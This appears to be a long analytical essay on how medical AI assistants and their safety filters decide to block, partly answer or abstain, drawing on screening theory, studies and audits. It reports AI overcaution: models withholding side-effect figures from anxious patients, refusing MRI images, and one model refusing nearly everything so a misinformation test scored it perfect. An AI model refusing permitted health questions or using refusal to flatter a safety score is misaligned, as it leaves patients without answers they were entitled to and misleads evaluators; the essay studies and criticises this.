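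The argument also gets weaker with time. Anthropic took about two months to build the August filter, which fits its estimate of weeks or months. Once a more precise filter exists, a wrongful block deprives the user of an answer that Fable 5 could otherwise have given. The present filter mostly blocks dual-use research, where the danger is most credible, so Anthropic has a stronger case for it than it had for blocking a question about low blood pressure. That earlier case depended almost entirely on the need for a quick launch.

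### Checking before deciding

A system can gather more information before deciding whether to answer or block. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for a doctor who can treat a patient, send the patient home or order another test. If disease is very unlikely, the doctor should send the patient home without testing, because a positive result would probably be false. If disease is very likely, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would probably be false. Testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease falls between the two thresholds.

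The same reasoning applies to a second check on a question. Suppose the check has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, and costs k each time. The two thresholds are:

lower threshold = (f × c + k) ÷ (f × c + s × L)

upper threshold = ((1 − f) × c − k) ÷ ((1 − f) × c + (1 − s) × L)

Suppose, as in the earlier two-stage example, that the check confirms 80% of harmful requests and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones. If running it costs a fiftieth as much as a wrongful block, the thresholds are:

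| L ÷ c | Answer if the probability of harm is below | Block if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 216 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 11.4 million | 1 in 215,000 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an average question falls just inside the testing zone when L ÷ c is 1,000. When L ÷ c is a million, the same question is far above the upper threshold, and the system should block it without checking further. A check that lets through a fifth of harmful requests would have to be much more sensitive to be useful when each one could contribute to a catastrophe.

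A clarifying question works well as a check when an honest answer would reveal the danger, as in the bromide case. It has low sensitivity against misuse because a poisoner can lie. It also requires a model that has read the user's message, which a preemptive block prevents unless the fallback model asks the question.

### Answering in part

OpenAI's safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, let a model give a partial answer. Training penalizes replies that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for serious violations, and rewards safe replies according to how helpful they are. A refusal can also earn reward if the model explains it and suggests a safe alternative. In reply to the question about igniting fireworks, for example, the model can withhold the electrical calculations and explain how to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

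OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained in this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse. It found that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful on dual-use questions, and that its unsafe answers were less serious. The models differed in other ways, but Yuan and colleagues reported similar gains in a controlled comparison of the two training methods.

A partial answer can be better than both a full answer and a block. Suppose an honest user loses a fifth as much from a partial answer as from a block, and the partial answer averts 90% of the harm. If L ÷ c is 1,000, a partial answer is the best choice when the probability of harm is between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 126. Many questions about medicines would suit a partial answer. If a parent asks about a painkiller overdose, the assistant could describe the warning signs and tell them to call a poisons line immediately, without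 stating a lethal dose.

Safe completions can replace filters only if the question reaches a capable model whose judgment withstands manipulation. Even then, a long series of general answers could add up to something dangerous. OpenAI kept a separate biology filter on GPT-5, so it evidently considers safe completions a supplement to filtering.

### Verified access for professionals

Vetting users can change the right setting even if the potential harm stays the same. With L ÷ c at a million and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best slope is 0.01, and the system should block many requests. If vetting reduced the base rate among approved users to 1 in 10 million, the best slope for them would be 10, and the system should block few of their requests.

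In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access to a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to organisations in the United States. Researchers can now apply through the programme to use the newest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

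Vetting can't remove the risk. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such a person would probably have passed a credential check, and could do more damage with a model's help than a beginner could. Someone might also steal an approved user's account. Exempting professionals therefore lowers p but may raise L. Developers would still need to monitor approved users.

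The programme also leaves out most of the people the June audit covered. A hospital doctor treating a poisoning may not qualify as a life-science researcher, and wouldn't have time to apply during an emergency. Patients have no credentials to show, so only a filter that makes fewer mistakes would help them.

### Warnings that people ignore

A system can also answer the question and attach a warning. The warning takes an honest user a few seconds to read, but it does nothing to stop a person who wants to cause harm. It helps mainly against bad advice or accidental injury, and only if people read it.

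Clinicians often override the alerts in prescribing software, which warn them when a new prescription could interact with another drug or trigger an allergy. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Overrides of Medication Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Isaac, Weissman et al., 2009) covered 233,537 alerts in three American states. Clinicians accepted 23.0% of allergy alerts and 9.2% of drug-interaction alerts. Severity made little difference, since they accepted 10.4% of the interaction alerts that the software rated most serious.

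*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode about half of all medication alerts. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate and the rest questionable. An override can be appropriate when, for example, a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. But frequent false alarms probably teach doctors to dismiss alerts without reading them. An assistant that attaches the same warning to every health answer is likely to have the same effect on patients.

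Prescribing software has one advantage over a blocking filter, because doctors can dismiss an alert they know is wrong. Where the main danger is to the user, a developer could offer a similar choice by showing a warning first and the answer on request. This option would defeat a filter against weapons, since an attacker would also request the answer.

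## Withholding an answer because it may be wrong

An assistant can give a doubtful answer with a warning and let the reader judge it, or it can abstain and withhold the answer. A gate that decides when to abstain is also a screening test, but it screens for the model's mistakes rather than dangerous requests. Mistakes are much more common. In a study of four chatbots by Draelos and colleagues, doctors judged between 5% and 13.5% of the answers unsafe, whereas the examples of blocking above assumed that one health question in 10,000 was harmful.

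### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to a 1970 paper by Chow on the tradeoff between a classifier's errors and its refusals to decide.

Suppose a model would answer 20 of 100 questions wrongly, and a gate withholds 40 of the answers, including 15 of the wrong ones:

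| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Given | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Coverage is 60%, and selective risk falls from 20% to 8.3% (5 ÷ 60). Users lose 25 correct answers to avoid 15 errors. Withholding 40 answers at random would have lost about 32 correct answers and avoided about 8 errors, leaving selective risk at about 20%.

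The gate withholds 75% of wrong answers and 31% of correct ones. Of the answers it withholds, 37.5% are wrong, and that share is as high as it is only because errors are common.

The gate's threshold sets a trade-off between coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers), much as a filter's threshold sets one between sensitivity and false positives. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) measured how selective risk changed with coverage for models that checked scientific claims and answered questions about biomedical abstracts. Withholding the least confident answers often halved the error rate among the rest.

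A lower selective risk doesn't necessarily leave people better off. In the example, the gate reduces the number of people who receive a correct answer from 80 in 100 to 55.

### Predicting a mistake from the question alone

Some questions are much more likely than others to produce errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that models tend to invent answers about facts that appear only once in their training data, such as an obscure person's birthday, but rarely get national capitals wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should be less reliable on the opening hours of a local clinic than on the symptoms of measles.

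A system can also use a probe, the kind of simple calculation that Anthropic's two-stage filter runs on numbers inside the model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly:

1. The model reads a question, and the researchers record its internal activity before it writes a word.
2. The model answers, and the researchers mark the answer right or wrong.
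3. They repeat this for many questions and fit a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
4. For a new question, the weighted sum gives a score before any answer exists.

Probes trained on trivia also predicted whether models would answer other kinds of factual questions correctly, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. When a model's answer was "I don't know", the probe's score was usually low.

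The method may work less well for models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple probe scored 0.64 on one such model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small neural network given the same numbers scored 0.76, so the numbers still contained the information, but it was harder to extract.

A check on a finished draft can use more information than a check on the question alone. In a Japanese study of cancer chatbots, one question was which hospital in one district of Sapporo would be best for bile duct cancer. Models often invent local details, so a check on the question could flag it as risky, but a check on the draft could look up the hospitals named and would have found that one of them didn't exist.

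In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared two checks for deciding when to withhold an answer, using 12 versions of small open models. The question-only check asked the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, and the finished-answer check showed it an answer and asked whether that was correct. For every 100 questions the models declined, the finished-answer check would have withheld about seven fewer correct answers than the models did. The question-only check would have withheld about six more, although that difference could be chance. The comparison is fragile because the question-only result changed when a rule-based grader replaced the AI grader.

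Another way to check a draft is to write a second one. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 difficult trivia questions twice, and withheld the answer if the same model judged its two drafts inconsistent. Their published scores imply these results:

| Model | Coverage, without and with the check | Selective risk, without and with the check | Correct answers lost per 100 questions | Errors avoided per 100 questions |
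|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99%, 70% | 28%, 13% | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 93%, 56% | 47%, 25% | 7 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 96%, 51% | 49%, 29% | 13 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67%, 54% | 45%, 37% | 3 | 10 |

All four models withheld more wrong answers than correct ones. The trade-off would probably be worse for everyday health questions, because models get fewer of them wrong.

A wrong answer can't mislead anyone until someone reads it, so an assistant can safely draft an answer and check it before showing it. Blocking the question before drafting an answer mainly saves time and money.

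### The confidence-target rule

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating that cost in the test instructions. The examiner sets a confidence target t and awards one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for an error. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

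expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The score is above zero only if the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the target, t, so the model should answer only then.

This is the threshold for blocking in another form. Blocking is justified when the probability of harm exceeds c ÷ (c + L). Here c is the one point earned for a correct answer, and L is the penalty for a wrong one, t ÷ (1 − t). With these values, the model should abstain when its probability of error exceeds 1 − t.

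The table applies the rule to the example's 100 questions. The model scores 80 points minus 20 penalties without the gate, and 55 points minus five penalties with it.

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Score without the gate | Score with the gate | Score for never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −100 | 10 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 | −1,900 | −440 | 0 |

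Using the gate is better than answering everything when an error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (25 ÷ 15). At a penalty of 99, even the gated model does more harm than good, because it still gives five wrong answers.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is always the best way to score well. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They argue that developers who select models by these scores end up with models that give confident guesses when they are uncertain.

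In medicine, no single target suits every question. A wrong dose for a baby could be fatal, while an error about the origin of a disease's name would do no harm. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to the real harm would be impractical, because the harm varies with the problem and the users. Some developers build one fixed penalty into a model's training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty produces only one level of caution. A hospital that wanted a more cautious model would have to retrain it.

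### Whether models follow the rule

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models the rule. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Moon's small models barely responded to the target. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, one model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low target and answering at a higher one. A high abstention rate therefore isn't evidence that a model has weighed its chance of being wrong.

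In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions from medical exams by removing a crucial fact, adding an option to abstain, or both. Adding the option generally affected the models' uncertainty and abstention much more than removing the fact did, even though a missing fact is a good reason to abstain. Using larger models or instructing them to reason step by step brought little improvement.

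Doctors seem to abstain more selectively than language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded answers to clinical questions and could decline to give a verdict. The physicians declined more often on harder questions, while the pattern varied from model to model. When a model confidently gives a wrong verdict, there is no signal that a doctor should look at the case.

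A developer can estimate each answer's chance of being right and have separate software, rather than the model, withhold answers that fall below a threshold. Moon found that this made abstention respond properly to the target. The method worked best when the estimates had been adjusted on the same questions used in the test. When they were adjusted on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, at a target of 75%, the method did worse than simply offering the models the option to abstain. Estimates adjusted on medical exams could similarly fail on patients' questions.

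### Numbers withheld from worried patients

Drug leaflets describe side effects as "common" or "rare", and patients may reasonably ask what those words mean. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) put such questions to four models in March 2025, with 800 prompts for each. They counted a response as an abstention if it gave no number, even if it answered at length in words.

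ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0%, Grok 2.0 in 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. The odds of a reply without a number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe and 4.63 times as high when the prompt was worded anxiously. Claude gave no number in 42.8% of its replies to anxious prompts. Anxious wording also made the replies 69% longer.

Withholding the numbers may have prevented many errors. When the researchers required a number, the models' average for "rare" was 4.2%, more than 40 times the upper limit of 0.1% in European Commission guidelines. Their averages for "common" ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%, above the guidelines' upper limit of 10%.

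But the models don't seem to have abstained because their numbers were unreliable. The official meaning of "rare" is the same for calm and frightened patients, so an anxious question is no reason to withhold it. Looking up the guideline would have been more useful than abstaining, because it would have given every patient a correct figure.

### Cancer chatbots with and without restricted sources

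Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested how restricting a chatbot to a trusted source affects its answers. They built six chatbots from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two could use only the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, two could use only Google search results, and two had no source beyond their training. Each answered 62 questions in Japanese, half of them on topics that the cancer website covered.

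Of the 372 responses, 31% gave no answer and 19% contained hallucinations, which the researchers defined to include invented names, false claims and unsupported statements that could cause medical harm. The versions differed greatly:

| Source | Questions answered | Coverage | Answers with hallucinations | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | 52 of 124 | 42% | 2 | 3.8% |
| Google results | 80 of 124 | 65% | 22 | 27.5% |
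| None | 124 of 124 | 100% | 48 | 38.7% |

The paper reports a hallucination rate of 18% for the Google versions, but that figure includes unanswered questions in the denominator. Of the answers those versions gave, 27.5% contained hallucinations.

Abstention explains only part of the improvement, because better information also produced more answers without hallucinations. On 62 questions about topics the cancer website covered, the chatbots restricted to it gave 50 such answers, compared with 35 from the chatbots with no source. The restricted chatbots still declined ten of these questions, although the website had the relevant information.

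On topics that the website didn't cover, the restricted chatbots answered no questions. The chatbots with no source gave 21 answers with hallucinations and 41 without, so declining to answer withheld about two answers without hallucinations for each one with them. That could be worthwhile when the error is a false claim that a mushroom treats cancer, and some of the 41 answers were too vague to be much of a loss. One reviewer classified most of the responses, consulting a more experienced doctor about doubtful cases, and both models are now old.

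Only 18 of the 116 non-answers included further information, such as the name of a cancer support centre. The others left the patient with nothing to act on, a problem the developers could have fixed with a standard message.

### How refusal can flatter a safety score

A test that counts only mistakes will give a perfect score to a model that never answers. This happened in a study of medical misinformation published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false health claims, including fabricated recommendations in hospital discharge notes.

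One model never accepted a false claim. Adiniaev and colleagues explain that it had refused nearly everything, so its score of 0% said little about its judgment. They don't name the model, but they are well placed to know, since two of them also worked on the misinformation study, according to the author list in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*

Suppose one model corrects 90 of 100 false claims and accepts the other 10, while a second model refuses to respond to 98 and corrects two. The second model gets a perfect score for susceptibility because it accepted none of the claims, but a patient who asks whether the advice in her discharge notes is right would usually be better off with the first.

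A model that refused everything would look perfect on a test made up entirely of false claims, just as a cancer test that always gives a positive result would look perfect in a trial where every participant has cancer. Adding true claims would expose the problem, because the model would fail to confirm any of them.

Counting every refusal as an error can distort a score in the opposite direction. In late 2024, Sozer, Sahin and colleagues asked three models whether 35,711 brain MRI images showed disease (*Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, 2025). GPT-4o still refused 28% of the images after three attempts. Its accuracy was 74.3% on the images it answered, but 53.5% if refusals counted as wrong. These models are now outdated, but the gap between the two figures shows why a study should report coverage alongside accuracy.

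GPT-4o's refusals also did little to identify images it would get wrong. Gemini answered every image and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o often answered an image when the researchers asked again, and its stated reasons for refusing the same image changed between attempts.

### Appropriate refusal in a consent chatbot

Some questions call for a refusal even if the model could answer them accurately. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot to explain a clinical study to people considering taking part. Participants must decide freely, so the chatbot should explain the risks but not advise anyone to join. Giorgi and colleagues use the term "appropriate refusal" for declining to give such advice, and also for declining questions that are misleading, ambiguous or outside the study documents.

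A classifier reads each question before the chatbot retrieves any information or writes an answer. If it classifies the question as unsuitable, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know and refers the person to the study team. Giorgi and colleagues tested several versions on 100 questions that the chatbot should decline and 36 that it should answer:

| Version | Unsuitable questions declined | Legitimate questions answered |
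|---|---|---|
| Approved answers chosen at random | 100 of 100 | 11 of 36 |
| Relevant approved answers, with the classifier | 97 of 100 | 25 of 36 |
| Relevant approved answers, without the classifier | 94 of 100 | 31 of 36 |
| Full consent document, without the classifier | 90 of 100 | 36 of 36 |

The version that received random information had a perfect refusal record because it rarely had relevant information to answer with. Giorgi and colleagues avoid rewarding this by plotting appropriate refusals against legitimate questions answered as the classifier's threshold changes. The resulting curve contains the same information as an ROC curve.

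Adding the classifier blocked three more unsuitable questions, a difference that could easily be chance, and six more legitimate ones. This tradeoff would look worse in real use if most participants ask reasonable questions. If 900 of 1,000 questions were legitimate, the same rates would mean blocking three more unsuitable questions and about 150 more legitimate ones.

Giorgi and colleagues suggest that higher-risk studies may justify more refusals, while a low-risk study could put usefulness first. Their study of cognitive training was low-risk, so by that reasoning the version that answered all 36 legitimate questions may have been the better choice. In this test, they counted only whether the chatbot answered, not whether its answers were correct.

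### When a clinician can take over

Patients usually want abstention to work, and they don't disguise their questions to get a wrong answer. Its measured performance should therefore last longer than that of a misuse filter that people are trying to evade. Admitting doubt also doesn't imply that the patient has done anything wrong.

As with a block, the harm from withholding an answer depends on what the patient gets instead. If a clinician soon provides an answer that is at least as good, the only harm is the delay. Suppose an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With no clinician available, the assistant should abstain when the probability of error exceeds 10%. If a clinician's reply reduces the harm from withholding to a tenth of what it was, the threshold falls to about 1.1% (0.1 ÷ 9.1), so the assistant should hand far more questions to the clinician.

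The consent chatbot comes close to these conditions. The study team knows the protocol, expects participants' questions, and can usually answer before they have to decide. A hospital's messaging service could work the same way if the assistant passed the question and the patient's record to a nurse. Telling the patient to see a doctor helps much less, because the patient still has to find one, get an appointment and explain everything again.

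Clinicians' time limits how many answers an assistant can refer for review. In the example of 100 questions, a clinician would review 40 answers to catch 15 errors, or fewer than three answers per error. That is a good yield, but at that rate a service that receives 10,000 questions a day would refer 4,000 of them. Clinicians who receive too many needless referrals may start to skim them, as they do with drug alerts.

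In an emergency, the delay from handing a question over to a clinician can harm the patient, however good the clinician is. If someone describes the signs of a stroke, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance immediately, even if it is too unsure to give a diagnosis.

An assistant can answer many uncertain questions by first asking for the missing fact, rather than refusing or referring the user to an expert. For example, it can ask for a child's weight before recommending a dose of ibuprofen.

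A health service could measure whether handing cases over to a physician helps. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* recommends checking whether errors are more common among the cases a model defers than among the rest, and whether a physician's review improves the result. If errors are no more common among the deferred cases, clinicians would catch as many mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the same size.

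## Judging a blocking system as a whole programme

An assistant that refers a difficult question to a clinician helps the patient only if a clinician is free to answer it. Similarly, a mammogram can save a woman with cancer only if she is then diagnosed and treated. Screening bodies therefore judge the whole programme as well as the test.

The World Health Organization's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for European governments, lists seven steps: identifying who is eligible, inviting them, testing them, referring those who test positive, diagnosing them, treating them and reporting the outcomes. Losses compound from step to step. Suppose 70% of the people invited attend, the test detects 90% of the cases among them, and 80% of those detected go for follow-up. The programme then diagnoses about half of the cases (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8), and a perfect test would raise that only to 56%.

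### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

Screening bodies still rely on ten criteria from the 1960s. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, proposed that:

1. The disease should be an important health problem.
2. Doctors should have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Patients should have access to diagnosis and treatment.
4. The disease should have an early stage that doctors can recognise.
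5. A suitable test should exist.
6. The public should find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors should understand how the disease develops.
8. The programme should have an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending.
10. The search for cases should continue over time.

Only two of the ten screening principles concern the test itself. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traces many of the ten to American work from the 1950s, which included a warning that false positives burden clinics and discredit screening. *Evaluating the Integration of Genomics into Cancer Screening Programmes* describes a later attempt to merge the many revised lists into 12 principles, eight of which overlap with the originals. Three of the four new principles cover the ethics and acceptability of the programme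 as a whole, its benefits and harms, and its quality management.

The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* also require evidence from randomised trials that a programme reduces death or illness. The committee sets a higher standard for screening than for many treatments because most of the people tested will never develop the condition (*What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening*, 2026).

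### Criteria that apply to filters

A rare harm can be important enough to screen for. Wilson and Jungner give the example of phenylketonuria, an extremely uncommon inherited disorder that has very serious consequences unless doctors treat it early in life. The rarity of biological attacks is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a filter against them.

**An adequate test.** Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high false-positive rate but wanted very few missed cases, which seems to favour a wide filter, but their own example involves a much milder trade-off. Among 100 women, 20 of them anaemic, raising the cut-off on a blood test finds four more cases and wrongly flags eight more healthy women, or two false alarms for each extra case. Widening the filter in the earlier example produces about 119,000 false alarms for each extra case.

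**A policy on whom to act on.** Many people have test results between healthy and ill. Wilson and Jungner cite a survey suggesting that about 13% of adults in England and Wales would count as diabetic by a common blood-sugar criterion, although nobody knew whether treating the milder cases helped. They advised treating only clear cases until trials settled the question. Anthropic does the opposite with Fable 5, where a request triggers the filter unless it looks very clearly safe. The danger of a catastrophe may justify that for specialist biology, but it is a weak reason to block borderline questions when the only risk is bad advice.

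**A useful next step.** Wilson and Jungner considered effective treatment perhaps the most important criterion for screening. WHO's *When is screening for cancer the right course of action?* (2022) calls it unethical to promote screening to people who can't get effective treatment. When a filter only refuses, someone who asked a harmless question still needs a good answer from another source, and someone at risk of suicide still needs help.

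**Continuing review.** In 1968, Wilson and Jungner doubted that mass X-ray screening for lung cancer was useful, because patients whose cancer it found early lived little longer than other patients. CT screening later reduced deaths among heavy smokers. A review can also lead to a programme being ended. Wilson and Jungner questioned whether mass chest X-rays were still worth the cost once a country had found its backlog of tuberculosis cases.

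The criteria on early stages and the development of disease are less useful here, because a harmful request doesn't grow slowly like a tumour.

### One filter measured against the criteria

The biology filter on Claude Fable 5.2 is meant to prevent misuse, but it also screens patients' questions. The table shows how far outsiders can check the filter.

| Criterion | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
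|---|---|---|
| Important harm | Anthropic's reasons and some tests of the model's abilities | How many people attempt misuse, and how likely they are to succeed |
| Adequate test | How often the filter fires on harmless questions they submit | Sensitivity, and the false-positive rate among real users |
| Policy on whom to act on | The restricted subjects, and the existence of a safety margin | How many blocks fall in the margin |
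| Useful next step | The fallback model's answers | How many users end up with no answer, and what they do next |
| Continuing review | Announced updates | Unannounced changes, and whether updates let more harmful requests through |

Outsiders could therefore measure much of the harm the filter causes but very little of its benefit. They can measure even the harm only because Anthropic notifies users when the model switches.

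Anthropic initially planned no such notice for another Fable 5 safeguard, which limited the model's usefulness for developing rival AI systems. The safeguard would have made the model less effective without switching to another model. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed this plan within 48 hours. If a developer treated health questions the same way, patients would unknowingly get worse answers, and auditors would have no simple way to count those answers.

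### A safety layer tested in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI safety layer by counting the errors that remained in patients' care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

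Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive alerts from AI Consult. The study compared 20,589 visits to these clinicians with 18,990 visits to their colleagues. For the colleagues, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned one. Korom and colleagues counted the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale as errors. The table gives the results for March and April 2025, after a month's induction:

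| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

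The ratings also showed how well the alerts matched the doctors' judgment. Doctors found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the final alert on diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% of those where it was green. The rate of errors in the choice of tests did not clearly differ by alert colour.

During the induction month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians often didn't see or act on the alerts, and 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Much of the benefit seems to have depended on how people responded to the alerts. The alerts also took time. The median visit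 lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for the others.

Fewer errors didn't clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't significant, and only about 39% answered the call. The later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found better diagnoses and treatment plans but no significant fall in treatment failure. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, so counting errors is more practical, though it is an imperfect substitute for measuring health.

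The ratings had weaknesses too. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

AI Consult advises clinicians and never blocks a patient's question, so the study can't show whether blocking works. But a developer could use the same methods to test a filter.

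### Measuring a filter's net effect

A developer could run a filter in shadow mode for randomly chosen users or questions, recording which questions it would have blocked while the main model answers them. This would be reckless for requests that look dangerous but reasonable for questions in the safety margin, which the developer already considers very likely harmless. Wilson and Jungner suggested a similar approach in medicine, randomly assigning borderline patients to treatment or no treatment to find the right cut-off.

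They also urged doctors to run such trials early. Once doctors give a treatment routinely, withholding it for a trial looks unethical, even if nobody knows whether it works. A filter could become just as hard to test. A good time for a trial is when a developer already plans to narrow its filter, as Anthropic did in August. The developer could give the new version to a random half of users first.

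A trial can be far smaller if it randomises only the questions on which two thresholds give different results. If the main model gives an acceptable answer to 86% of those questions and the fallback model to 84%, the trial would need about 5,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If those questions were 7% of all health questions, a trial that randomised every health question would need about a million in each group, because most questions would get the same answer either way.

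A developer would have to randomise users rather than questions to measure whether a block discourages someone from asking again. This would also measure the harm from conversations staying on the fallback model after a block.

Comparisons without randomisation are hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap could mean that Opus is weaker or that the diverted tasks were harder. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when it attempted the test on its own, so the diverted tasks may even have been easier than average.

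**Following blocked users.** A week after a block, a developer could ask consenting users whether they found an answer, where they found it and what they did. Clinicians should also check that answer, because people can be satisfied with bad care. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A blocked user who doesn't complain may have accepted a bad answer.

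**Expert review.** Experts could do the blind labelling suggested earlier on random samples of both blocked and passed questions. If they found nothing harmful in 1,000 blocked questions, they could be 95% confident that the predictive value was below about 0.3%. Harmful requests are much rarer among passed questions, so reviewers should sample more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, then adjust the results for this. Two experts should label some of the same questions, as Penda's doctors did for about a quarter of the sampled visits, to show how much the labels depend on the labeller.

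Adiniaev and colleagues recommend an audit with a fixed set of questions at each release and update. They warn that under current practice, an update could double the fallback rate on ordinary health questions without anyone noticing. Their 500 questions would be enough to detect a rise from 7% to 14%, but might miss a rise from 7% to 9%. Auditors should submit each question several times, because the result can vary.

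The test set also needs harmful requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks nothing would get a perfect score. Auditors should keep some questions secret so that a developer can't get a good score just by training the filter on the published ones.

### What developers should report

A developer that runs these studies would have the figures needed to judge its filter. Most of them could be public:

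| Figure | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Share of health questions flagged, by subject | Everyone |
| False-positive rate on questions that experts have confirmed as harmless | Everyone |
| Share of blocks in the safety margin | Everyone |
| Share of flagged questions that got a full answer, a partial answer or none | Everyone |
| Clinicians' ratings of the main and fallback models' answers to the same questions | Everyone |
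| Predictive value in a random sample of blocks | Everyone |
| Date of each change, with results on the fixed set before and after | Everyone |
| Sensitivity, including on disguised requests | A minimum for everyone, the exact figure for independent auditors |
| Exact thresholds and examples of missed requests | Independent auditors only |

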